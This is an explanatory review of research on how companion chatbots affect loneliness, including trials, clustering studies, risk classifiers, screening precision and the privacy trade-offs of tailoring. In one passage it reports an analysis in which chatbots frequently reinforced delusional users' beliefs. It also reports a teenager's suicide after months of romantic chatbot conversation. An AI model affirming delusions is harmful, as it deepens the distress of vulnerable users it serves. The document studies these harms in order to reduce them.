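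The researchers tested nine interactions involving intensity, self-disclosure and network size. Only the interaction between intensity and network size is certain to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. In that interaction, heavy use looked better for isolated people.

An obvious alternative explanation for the self-disclosure result is that people in a crisis have more to confide and lower well-being, whatever the chatbot does. In the donated chats, 60.8% of the most personal conversations dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. Like network size in this survey, intensity and self-disclosure are not true moderators.

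Liu and colleagues found that companion-chatbot users with longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10). After they adjusted for personality, social network and problematic use, the association was no longer significant (0.06, p = 0.13). But longer sessions may cause problematic use, so adjusting for it could hide part of a real effect.

Liu and colleagues also found that longer sessions went with slightly more loneliness among people who were strongly drawn to somebody close to them, but not among others. They suggest that the first group may experience time with a chatbot as time away from someone they value. If so, people who have good company lose the most by using a chatbot. But the p-value for this interaction was 0.049 in an exploratory analysis, so chance could easily explain it.

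### Loneliness before and after people start

The year-long study from Dunn's laboratory offers better evidence on whether loneliness or social chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months.

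Folk and Dunn found that loneliness predicted more chatbot use later, and chatbot use predicted more loneliness. Both results came from a question about how emotionally isolated people felt. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also used chatbots more later, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict weaker connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

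The researchers accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, which could have affected both social connection and chatbot use. Breakups tended to lower social connection but did not predict more chatbot use. This makes them a less likely explanation for the main result, but it doesn't rule out slower changes, such as a fading friendship.

Both links describe people on average. The first shows that lonely people are more likely to become users, but neither shows that a given amount of use harms lonely people more than it harms others. Lonely people could still be harmed more in total because they chat more. Suppose each evening per week spent with a chatbot raises anyone's loneliness by 0.02 SD, and lonely people chat on five evenings a week while others chat on one. Loneliness then rises by 0.10 SD among lonely people and 0.02 SD among others. A trial that gave people access to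 a chatbot and let them choose how much to use it would find a larger effect among lonely people, but a trial that fixed everyone's use at three evenings a week would find the same effect in both groups.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compares the same people's Reddit posts before and after they took up a companion. The researchers identified 3,451 Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these users with three groups: people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

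The researchers first matched people on their earlier characteristics, then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 4.5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points.

Replika users came to write more about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and other people, and they expressed more grief. Attributing these changes to Replika assumes that, without it, their writing would have changed as much as the comparison group's did. That is doubtful because people may install a companion app just as their lives are getting worse. The date of a first post also shows only roughly when someone started using Replika, and a forum about AI companions gives people more occasion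 to write about being lonely.

The removal of Replika's erotic role-play in February 2023 may account for some of the grief and despair, since the researchers looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the forum's moderators pinned suicide hotlines at the time. Distress over losing a companion is a different harm from any caused by talking to it. The main estimates are also averages over all the Replika users, so they do not show which users fared better or worse.

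### Sorting users into types

Some researchers sort users into types, which seems closer to the question of who is harmed. Liu and colleagues used k-means clustering. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the software assigns each person to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculating the averages until nobody changes cluster. Of the seven clusters in this study, the largest was the "well-adjusted moderate users" (23%).

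The most quoted contrast is between two clusters with similarly high scores for problematic use.

| Cluster | Share of users | Problematic use (SD) | Loneliness (SD) | Session length (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | +0.75 | −0.24 | +0.68 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | +0.59 | +0.68 | −0.27 |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as similar patterns of use leading to very different outcomes. But the less lonely cluster had much longer sessions, so the patterns were not that similar. It is also unclear whether loneliness was an outcome. A later review by Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, lists it among the variables that defined the clusters. If so, the clusters were bound to differ in loneliness.

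The boundaries are also blurred. The silhouette score compares each person's average distance to members of their own cluster (a) with the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster (b):

(b − a)/max(a, b)

A score near 1 means someone clearly belongs in their cluster, 0 means they are on a border, and a negative score means they are closer to another cluster. The average was −0.04, so a typical user fitted a neighbouring cluster about as well as their own.

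Sahandi and Banks used a more formal method, latent profile analysis. It assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical scores, and finds the group sizes and typical scores that make the observed data most likely. It then gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Suppose 60% of users belong to a group that averages 2 on a closeness scale and 40% to a group that averages 5, with an SD of 1 in both. Someone who scores 4 is one SD from the second average and two from the first, so their probability of belonging to the second group is 0.4e^(−0.5)/(0.4e^(−0.5) + 0.6e^(−2)), or about 75%.

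Sahandi and Banks studied 467 people who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them on general-purpose assistants. They grouped participants into profiles using five measures, including how useful people found the AI, how close they felt to it and how much they attributed feelings to it. They then compared the profiles on loneliness and on relatedness, meaning the sense of closeness and care that people got from talking to the AI, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

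| Profile | Share | Loneliness | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The first figure is unsurprising because the profiles were partly based on how bonded people felt to the AI. The most bonded users were the least lonely, but there were only about 30 of them. They may also have counted the AI's company when they answered the loneliness questions.

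The number of profiles was partly a matter of judgement. Researchers usually compare solutions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra groups. Six profiles had a lower, and therefore better, BIC than five (6,784 against 6,986), but Sahandi and Banks chose five because the sixth only split existing groups. They describe the five as positions along a continuum, so the profiles may be ranges on a single scale, as "short", "medium" and "tall" are ranges of height.

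Both methods group people by their scores at one moment, not by the chatbot's effect on them, so they would produce types even if the chatbot had never changed anybody's loneliness. Researchers can't fix this by adding non-users, because nobody without a chatbot can be "intimate-bonded" or "fulfilled dependent". They could instead form profiles from characteristics recorded before use, such as loneliness, network size and reasons for wanting company, and randomly assign people in each profile to a chatbot or a comparison condition. They could then test whether the chatbot's effect differs between profiles, as with any other moderator.

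### Attachment style and emotional state

Attachment style describes how readily people seek closeness and how much they fear losing it. Anxiously attached people could plausibly gain more from a companion that is always available, or come to depend on it more. There is little evidence either way. The breakup chatbot trial found no significant difference by anxious or avoidant attachment, but it was too small to rule out a large difference. Attachment style is distinct from attachment to the chatbot, which forms during use and may mediate its effects.

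Pang and colleagues propose more broadly that AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with an AI, and who reported good, neutral and bad effects. The interviews can't establish whether AI intensified people's feelings or the feelings simply persisted, since people who feel bad at the start often still feel bad later. They also covered only continuing relationships, which left out people who had given up on an AI partner.

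A trial could test the idea that a chatbot amplifies mood. Suppose that in the comparison group, each extra SD of mood at the start goes with an extra 0.7 SD at the end. If the idea is right, the figure should be higher in the chatbot group, perhaps 0.8. The difference of 0.1 is the interaction between starting mood and the chatbot.

### Are isolated people harmed most or helped most?

Isolated people may be harmed most, partly because they are more likely to use chatbots for companionship and to confide in them. People who feel isolated also tend to use chatbots more a few months later. Each hour that chatting takes away from time with other people may harm them more, too. Someone with a single friend could lose most of their company by seeing that friend less, whereas someone with ten friends might hardly notice seeing one of them less. Isolated people also have fewer people around to notice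 if their chatbot use becomes excessive. If use also deepens isolation, as Folk and Dunn's results suggest it might, the two could reinforce each other and small effects could build up.

Isolated people may gain the most from a companion chatbot because it can't replace time with friends if they have no friends. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the companion compared far more favorably with sitting alone than with talking to a person. In Zhang and colleagues' preprint, heavy use was associated with a larger rise in well-being among people with small social networks. In the Mexican trial of a mental-health app, women who started out worse gained more on average, though that app was not designed for companionship.

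Dunn, whose own studies are mostly unfavourable to chatbots, accepts part of this second case. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn compares chatbots to crisps, saying crisps are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. Dunn also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. The same article describes an experiment in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it in real life later. Rehearsing with a chatbot could bring isolated people more company, though the experiment did not specifically recruit isolated people.

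The observational evidence can't settle the dispute, because much of it would look the same if chatbots affected everyone equally and isolated people were more likely to use them. Trials and repeated measurements could distinguish between the three possibilities.

| What researchers could observe | Isolated people are harmed most | Isolated people gain most | The effect is the same for everyone |
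|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a fixed amount of use on loneliness after six months | Worse for isolated people | Better for isolated people | Equal |
| Effect of use on isolated people's time with others | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Changes as much as other people's |
| Effect of stopping, after any grief has passed | Isolated people improve most | Isolated people become lonelier | Equal |

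The first row describes the most direct test. Researchers would have to recruit people who were not already regular users and measure their networks before assignment. The test needs thousands of people, and more if the groups are unequal in size, so researchers should recruit isolated people deliberately. The trial should also last months so that slow effects have time to appear.

Both sides could also be right about different people. A companion can only displace relationships that a person already has, so the people most at risk may be those with one or two fragile friendships, and the people who gain most may be those with nobody at all. A statistical model that assumes the effect of companion use changes linearly with network size would miss this pattern. Zhang and colleagues' questions about relatives and friends allowed "none" as an answer, so a trial that used them could analyse people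 with no confidants separately.

### Minors and people in clinical care

Evidence is especially thin for minors, who often come up in discussions of risk. About three-quarters of American teenagers in a survey by Robb and Mann (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, had used an AI companion. Yet none of the randomised trials of companion-style use in the earlier sections was designed to study minors. The surveys by Zhang, Liu, and Sahandi and their colleagues covered only adults, and the average age in Folk and Dunn's study was 40. The Gallup survey included people as young as 15, but it could not separate cause from effect.

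Age differences among adults are a poor guide to how companion use affects teenagers. In Zhang and colleagues' first survey, older users reported slightly higher well-being and more intensive use, but this doesn't show how the effect of companion use varies with age. A developer could not infer the effect on 14-year-olds, who are still learning how to make and keep friends, even from a clear difference between 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

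*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* provides the closest randomised evidence on how companionship itself affects people with a mental illness, through its comparison of 31 Replika users with signs of vulnerability. That group included people with mental health conditions, loneliness or low self-esteem, so the comparison can't show how any one diagnosis changes the effect. The women in the Mexican trial were distressed, but the researchers did not select them for being in clinical care. None of the surveys above reports whether people with a particular diagnosis fared differently.

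Some of the worst reported cases involve these groups. Pang and colleagues mention a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of romantic conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The teenager's family sued the company. Such cases justify looking for serious harm, but they can't show how often it happens or who is most at risk, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or would have been in crisis anyway.

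Trials are badly suited to finding harm this rare. Suppose that during a study, one in 1,000 people without a chatbot has a severe crisis, compared with two in 1,000 people with a chatbot. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even the French trial would have had only about a 30% chance.

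## Deciding when a difference justifies treating users differently

A developer who wants to protect vulnerable users could identify them with a risk score or an effect score. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to come to harm. An effect score estimates how much a particular change in the chatbot's behaviour would help that person, so it is a CATE with the changed chatbot as the treatment and the usual one as the comparison. The two scores can rank users very differently, though people often confuse them.

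### Ranking by risk or by effect

Suppose a developer is considering having a companion chatbot suggest every few days that the user contact a friend. These invented figures show how many people in each of three groups of 1,000 would be lonely six months later.

| Group | Lonely with the usual chatbot | Lonely with the changed one | Fewer lonely people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housebound, no friends nearby | 60% | 61% | −10 |
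| New to the city | 30% | 18% | 120 |
| Settled, with friends nearby | 10% | 9% | 10 |

The housebound group has the highest risk, but the suggestions mostly remind its members of what they can't do. Making the change only for them would leave ten more people lonely, while making it only for the newcomers would leave 120 fewer people lonely. A software change costs about the same for any number of users, so the developer mainly needs to know which users it helps at all. A charity with few volunteers would have to look for the largest effects.

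*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two kinds of ranking using a trial of 25,167 community-college students in New York. A random half got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The researchers used the results to estimate how many students would have renewed on time if the half who got reminders had been chosen in other ways.

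| Who gets reminders | Renewed on time |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to renew without one | about 38.5% |
| A random half | about 40% |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 41.2% |

Sending reminders to the students at highest risk of missing the deadline worked worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues suspect that those students were the hardest to persuade, and that a reminder works best on people who are already close to applying. A simpler model did slightly better than the forest. It predicted each student's chance of renewing without a reminder and assumed a reminder shifts everyone's odds equally, which makes the effect largest for students with a middling chance of renewing.

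Under that assumption, a risk score can still rank people correctly by effect if everyone's risk is well below half, because the effect then rises steadily with risk. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) sets out this kind of condition. For rare crises among chatbot users, a risk score may therefore be a fair substitute for an effect estimate, as it was for the soldiers with PTSD. It works poorly for loneliness, because loneliness is common and the same change might reduce it in some people and increase it in others.

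Medical evidence also favours effect scores, though it is less secure. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 high-risk patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics began to prioritise patients by predicted benefit from extra support, while others continued to use predicted risk. Patients at the clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months. But the clinics were not randomised, and several of the researchers work for the company that provided the support. The gain also looks too big for the support alone to explain. The 31% of patients who took it up had 208 fewer visits and stays on the same measure, which would account for an overall reduction of only about 64. Other differences between the clinics may explain the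 rest.

Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reports an even larger advantage for intensive blood-pressure treatment. Choosing patients by estimated effect cut their cardiovascular risk by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when choosing them by blood pressure. I would not take the first figure at face value, because

 the treatment reduced risk by a quarter overall, and at that rate a cut of 9.4 points needs a starting risk of 37%.

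### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 0.5% of 100,000 users are at serious risk, such as a suicidal crisis, and that a classifier flags users whose conversations suggest this risk. It flags 80% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
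| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 5,375 flags are right, so the classifier's precision is about 7%. Precision is low because there are 199 people not at risk for every person who is, so even a small error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms. The next table shows the precision for other base rates and specificities, with sensitivity still at 80%.

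| Share of users at risk | 95% specificity | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2% | 11% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 29% | 80% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% | 98% |

Developers can usually raise specificity by requiring stronger signs before flagging anyone, but they then miss more people at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this trade-off, and the company accepts some false alarms to detect a useful share of risky conversations.

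Screening every week makes the problem worse. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the people not at risk each week, and the errors were independent, it would flag 93% of those people at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist working on a book about suicide.

Human reviewers could remove many false alarms, but not at this scale. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The classifier in the example would flag 43 million of them. At five minutes each, checking one week's flags would take about 90,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

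Missed cases are a problem too, as a test of parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode suggests. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. If the alerts were switched on, 12 misses in 12 independent tries would put their sensitivity below about 22%.

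OpenAI disputes that the safeguards were switched on. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, quotes a spokesperson as saying that they can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended first. The testers reply that some accounts had been linked long enough. The testers did receive alerts for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for repeated signs probably reduces false alarms, but an alert that comes weeks late may be useless in a crisis.

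### When to act on an alarm

Whether a precision of 7% is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is really at risk, B the benefit of the action to someone at risk, and C its cost to someone who is not. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Acting is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so the rule is to act if

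p > C/(B + C)

With 4,975 false alarms for 400 correct ones, B must be more than 4,975/400, or about 12, times as large as C.

The same flag can therefore justify one action and not another. Adding a helpline number to a reply does very little harm to a user who doesn't need it. If B is 200 times C, the threshold is 0.5%, and a 7% chance is more than enough to justify adding the number. Telling a teenager's parents does much more harm when the alarm is false, because the teenager may stop confiding in anyone. If B is only five times C, the threshold is 17%, and the developer should not tell the parents based on this flag alone.

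B is the benefit of the action, not the value of avoiding the crisis. If a message prevents one crisis for every 50 people at risk who see it, B is a fiftieth of the value of preventing one. The rule therefore needs both scores from the start of this section, the risk score for p and the effect score for B. B may be negative, for example if an abrupt referral drives away someone who has nobody else to talk to. Experts don't always agree on which replies help. Clinicians who rated replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

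C is easy to underestimate. OpenAI also tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. That is reassuring for most users, but the people a classifier wrongly flags are rarely having everyday chats, and may be grieving or worried about a friend.

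Average precision can also be above the threshold when some flags are too weak to act on. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,375 flagged users show strong signs and 300 of them are at risk, while 100 of the other 4,375 are at risk. The probability of being at risk is 30% in the first group and 2.3% in the second. If B is 20 times C, the threshold is 4.8%, so the developer should act only on the strong flags, even though the average for all flagged users is 7%.

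### Harms too rare for trials

Trials of a few thousand people are far too small to detect a rise in rare severe harms, so finding none in a trial is weak evidence of safety. If none of n users is harmed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. A trial in which 3,000 people use a chatbot without a crisis is therefore compatible with a risk of one in 1,000, which would be 800,000 people among 800 million users.

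Reports of individual incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. Developers can learn from such chats which replies to prevent. But because the analysis covered people who were already delusional, it can't show how often chatbots cause delusions.

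A case-control study starts with people who have come to harm and compares their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who have not. Suppose that 60 of 500 people admitted to hospital in a suicidal crisis had used a companion chatbot every night in the previous month, compared with 60 of 1,000 others. The odds ratio is (60/440)/(60/940), or 2.1, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 3.1. For a rare outcome, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. If the risk is one in 10,000 without nightly use, it is about 2.1 in 10,000 with it. If the link is causal, the number needed to harm is about 9,000. A trial would need roughly 190,000 people per group to detect that difference in risk.

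However, the link may not be causal. People may start chatting every night because a crisis is developing, and patients or bereaved families may remember chatbot use better than others do. Dated chat logs would solve the memory problem but would only partly settle whether the crisis led to the chatting.

Companies hold those logs, and a few have published totals. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of its weekly users who showed signs of each of three problems. The last column applies those percentages to 800 million users.

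| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. The figures also depend heavily on the detector's accuracy. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users. If its sensitivity were 80% and OpenAI had not corrected for detection errors, an apparent 0.15% would correspond to a true share of about 0.06%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

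ChatGPT may not have harmed any of these users. Someone who mentions a suicide plan may have had it before opening the app, and the totals include no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. ABC7 News also mistakenly reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The figure apparently comes from a test in which 91% of replies met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

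OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to 凤凰网, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

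A company could answer such questions by randomly assigning its users to different versions of its model. OpenAI would need about a million people per version, a tiny fraction of its users, to detect a fall from 0.15% to 0.135% in the share who show signs of suicidal planning. It would still have to check that the version with the lower rate had not just made people less willing to mention their plans.

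### Protecting everyone a little or a few people a lot

In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose contrasted two ways of preventing disease. A high-risk strategy identifies and protects the people in most danger, while a population strategy slightly lowers everyone's risk. Rose argued that the population strategy often prevents more cases because many people at small risk can account for more cases than a few at high risk.

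Chatbot use could follow this pattern. Suppose 2% of users chat for hours at a stretch and run ten times the risk of everyone else. They still account for only 17% of the cases. Halving their risk would prevent about 8% of all cases, so a change that lowered everyone's risk by 10% would prevent more. In general, the population strategy prevents more cases if

reduction for everyone > share of cases in the targeted group × reduction in that group

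Dementia seems to fit Rose's argument. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years and found that most cases arose among people at normal risk, and that most people at high risk never developed dementia.

The argument is weaker when a few people account for most of the cases, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes. The classifier above finds 80% of the people at risk by flagging 5% of users. If targeted help halved the risk for the people it finds, a change for everyone would have to cut risk by 40% to prevent as many cases.

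The reductions assumed for each strategy matter as much as the shares. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* recounts a dispute over an analysis by Manuel and colleagues that favoured the high-risk strategy for heart disease. Critics objected that the analysis assumed that patients would benefit as much in routine care as in trials, and that a population strategy would lower cholesterol by only 2%, although falls of 10% to 18% had occurred elsewhere. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a targeted feature will work as designed while using a cautious estimate for a better default model.

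Rose also recognised that a population strategy exposes everyone to its side effects. *Combating Disease Mongering* says later enthusiasts forgot this warning. In a chatbot, constant reminders to see other people could annoy millions of users who already do. Frohlich and Potvin, cited by Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, argue that universal measures can also widen inequalities, because people with more resources find it easier to act on them. For example, a suggestion to call a friend is most useful to people who have friends. But Dockweiler and colleagues also warn that systems that tailor messages to individuals treat vulnerability as a personal trait and leave its social causes alone. A chatbot that detects a user's isolation can't, for instance, restore the local bus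 route whose closure contributed to it.

Even correct calculations may not settle whether to treat users differently. The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that there are ethical reasons both to help the people in greatest danger and to do the most good overall, and that the two can conflict. A developer could reasonably choose to help the users at highest risk, even if this prevented somewhat fewer cases overall.

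### When one rule for everyone is better

In the screening example, the classifier does not flag 94,625 users, of whom 100 are at risk and 94,525 are not. A developer should skip the classifier and act for everyone only if B is more than 945 times C.

| Benefit to a person at risk (B) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 times C | Act for nobody |
| 12 to 945 times C | Act for flagged users |
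| More than 945 times C | Act for everyone |

Protections that burden users very little, such as a helpline number in the app's menu, belong in the bottom row. So does any change that users not at risk would also welcome, since C is then zero or negative. The middle row covers fewer cases if classifying users has its own harms, such as the loss of privacy when a company infers someone's state of mind. Treating everyone can also be the better choice when risk is widespread. In the simulation in *Strategies for Primary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease Based on Risk Stratification*, giving high-dose statins to all middle-aged and older adults produced better results than every strategy that selected them by risk, even after counting side effects.

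For everyday loneliness, the developer is usually choosing between versions of the chatbot. Separate versions are worth considering only if different groups do best with different ones. Suppose a warm version improves well-being by 0.10 SD in half of users and worsens it by 0.05 SD in the other half, compared with a neutral version. Giving everyone the warm version yields an average gain of 0.025 SD. Matching each user to the right version doubles that to 0.05 SD. But if the developer puts 20% of users in the wrong group, the gain falls to 0.035 SD, and if it misplaces more than a third, giving everyone the warm version is better.

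None of the trials of companion-style use in the earlier sections has shown such a reversal between versions, so a single version is the better choice for everyday loneliness for now. A single version can still respond to what people tell it. For example, a rule to offer crisis support to anyone who describes a plan to die applies to every user, and the developer doesn't have to predict who will need it.

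## Deciding what the system may know about a user

A chatbot can respond to what people tell it without keeping any record of who they are. To tailor the chatbot's behaviour further, a developer has to learn something about each user, by asking or by inferring it. The gain may be small. In the last section's example, putting every user in the right group raised average well-being by only 0.025 SD more than giving everybody the warm version. The developer has to weigh that gain against the risks of keeping a file on people's loneliness or despair.

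The table orders the options by how much the system has to learn and keep.

| Option | What the system learns | Who can see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same safe default for everyone | Nothing | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Settings the user chooses | What the user wants | The user and the company | Until the user changes them |
| A short voluntary check-in | What the user chooses to report | The user and the company | One conversation, or longer if the user agrees |
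| A response to the current conversation | What the messages suggest | The model | Until the conversation ends |
| A counter kept on the device | Minutes or number of sessions | The user | Until it resets |
| Age prediction | Whether the user is probably under 18 | The company and the user | Until the prediction changes or the user proves their age |
| A stored risk score | How likely the user is to come to harm | The company, and sometimes a relative or the police | As long as the company decides |

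### What a safe default can miss

The same answer can be safe for most people and risky for a few. In *Safe for Whom*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance that any user might ask. Professionals in the two fields then described imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, isolated and chronically ill. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it.

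When the judge had no client profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When it had the profile, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. For medium-vulnerability clients, scores fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on finance questions. For low-vulnerability clients, scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

Users might supply the missing facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. They added either the facts professionals considered most relevant or the facts users said they would be most likely to mention. The results were similar, partly because the two lists largely overlapped.

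These results don't show that collecting more data about users would make a model's answers safer, because no model received a client's full profile. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts. The judge may score any answer lower after reading about a client's debts and illnesses, because that client has more to lose from a mistake. The low scores would then reflect the client's risk, and not how much a better-informed answer could reduce it.

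The study also tested advice, where a person's income can determine whether a repayment plan is safe, and not companionship.

### Asking the user

User settings require no inference. A user could switch off romantic role-play, ask for a reminder at midnight or name somebody to contact in a crisis. ChatGPT offers the last option as a "Trusted Contact". According to OpenAI, a small team of trained reviewers looks at a worrying conversation and may then send the contact a short message, which gives the general reason, that self-harm came up, but includes no part of the conversation.

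Settings don't help people who never open the menu or who like the feature that is harming them. Someone deeply attached to a chatbot, for example, is unlikely to make it less warm. The settings a user chooses can also reveal sensitive information, since naming a crisis contact may tell the company that the user expects a crisis.

In a check-in, the chatbot could ask the three questions from the short loneliness scale, or just ask whether the user wants advice or someone to listen. The overlap that Kempermann and colleagues found suggests people would volunteer much of what professionals want to know, at least about health and money. But the users in that study only ranked what they would share, and people may be less open about loneliness.

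The people a check-in is meant for may be the ones who skip it. Suppose 20% of users are lonely, and 30% of lonely users answer, compared with 60% of everyone else. Then only 11% of the people who answer are lonely. A developer who applied that figure to all users would think loneliness was about half as common as it is.

### Reading the conversation and counting the minutes

A model can also infer distress from the current conversation and adjust its replies without storing the inference. OpenAI, for example, has moved sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. Inferring distress this way can help people who would never fill in a check-in, if their messages show that something is wrong. It misses people who hide their distress and those whose warning signs are spread over several days. Someone might say on Monday that they lost their job, say on Thursday that they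 are giving away their dog, and ask on Saturday about medication doses.

Discarding the inference doesn't discard the conversation. If the company stores the transcript, anybody with access to it can make the same inference again.

A timer that reminds users to take a break needs only the time they spend chatting. If the timer runs on the user's phone, the company doesn't need to receive the total. But most chatbots run on company servers, which receive every message as it is sent, so the company could reconstruct the total from its logs unless it deletes them. A timer on one device also undercounts the use of someone who switches between a phone and a laptop, and it misses someone who chats for only ten minutes at a time but does so whenever they might have called a friend. It will also interrupt people who are using the chatbot productively for long periods, such as a novelist at work.

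Phones could in principle look for signs of distress themselves. But *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) explains that the models that fit on a phone are less capable and slow it down when they run. The paper describes Google's compromise, in which secure hardware on a server summarises the data and releases only totals with added noise. These totals can be used to learn about users in general, but not to respond to a particular user.

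### Age prediction

Age prediction creates a lasting inference about the user. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how old the account is. Its prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and can change later. The system may therefore move an adult to the teenage version after months in the adult one.

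Users can see which category they are in. Adults can leave the teenage version by giving a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI does not receive the image. It stops predicting a user's age only after it receives more reliable information, either a date of birth or an age estimate.

The system misclassifies some minors as adults and some adults as minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version and reluctant to prove their age. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would treat people of uncertain age as under 18, which reduces the number of minors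 classified as adults but increases the number of adults classified as minors.

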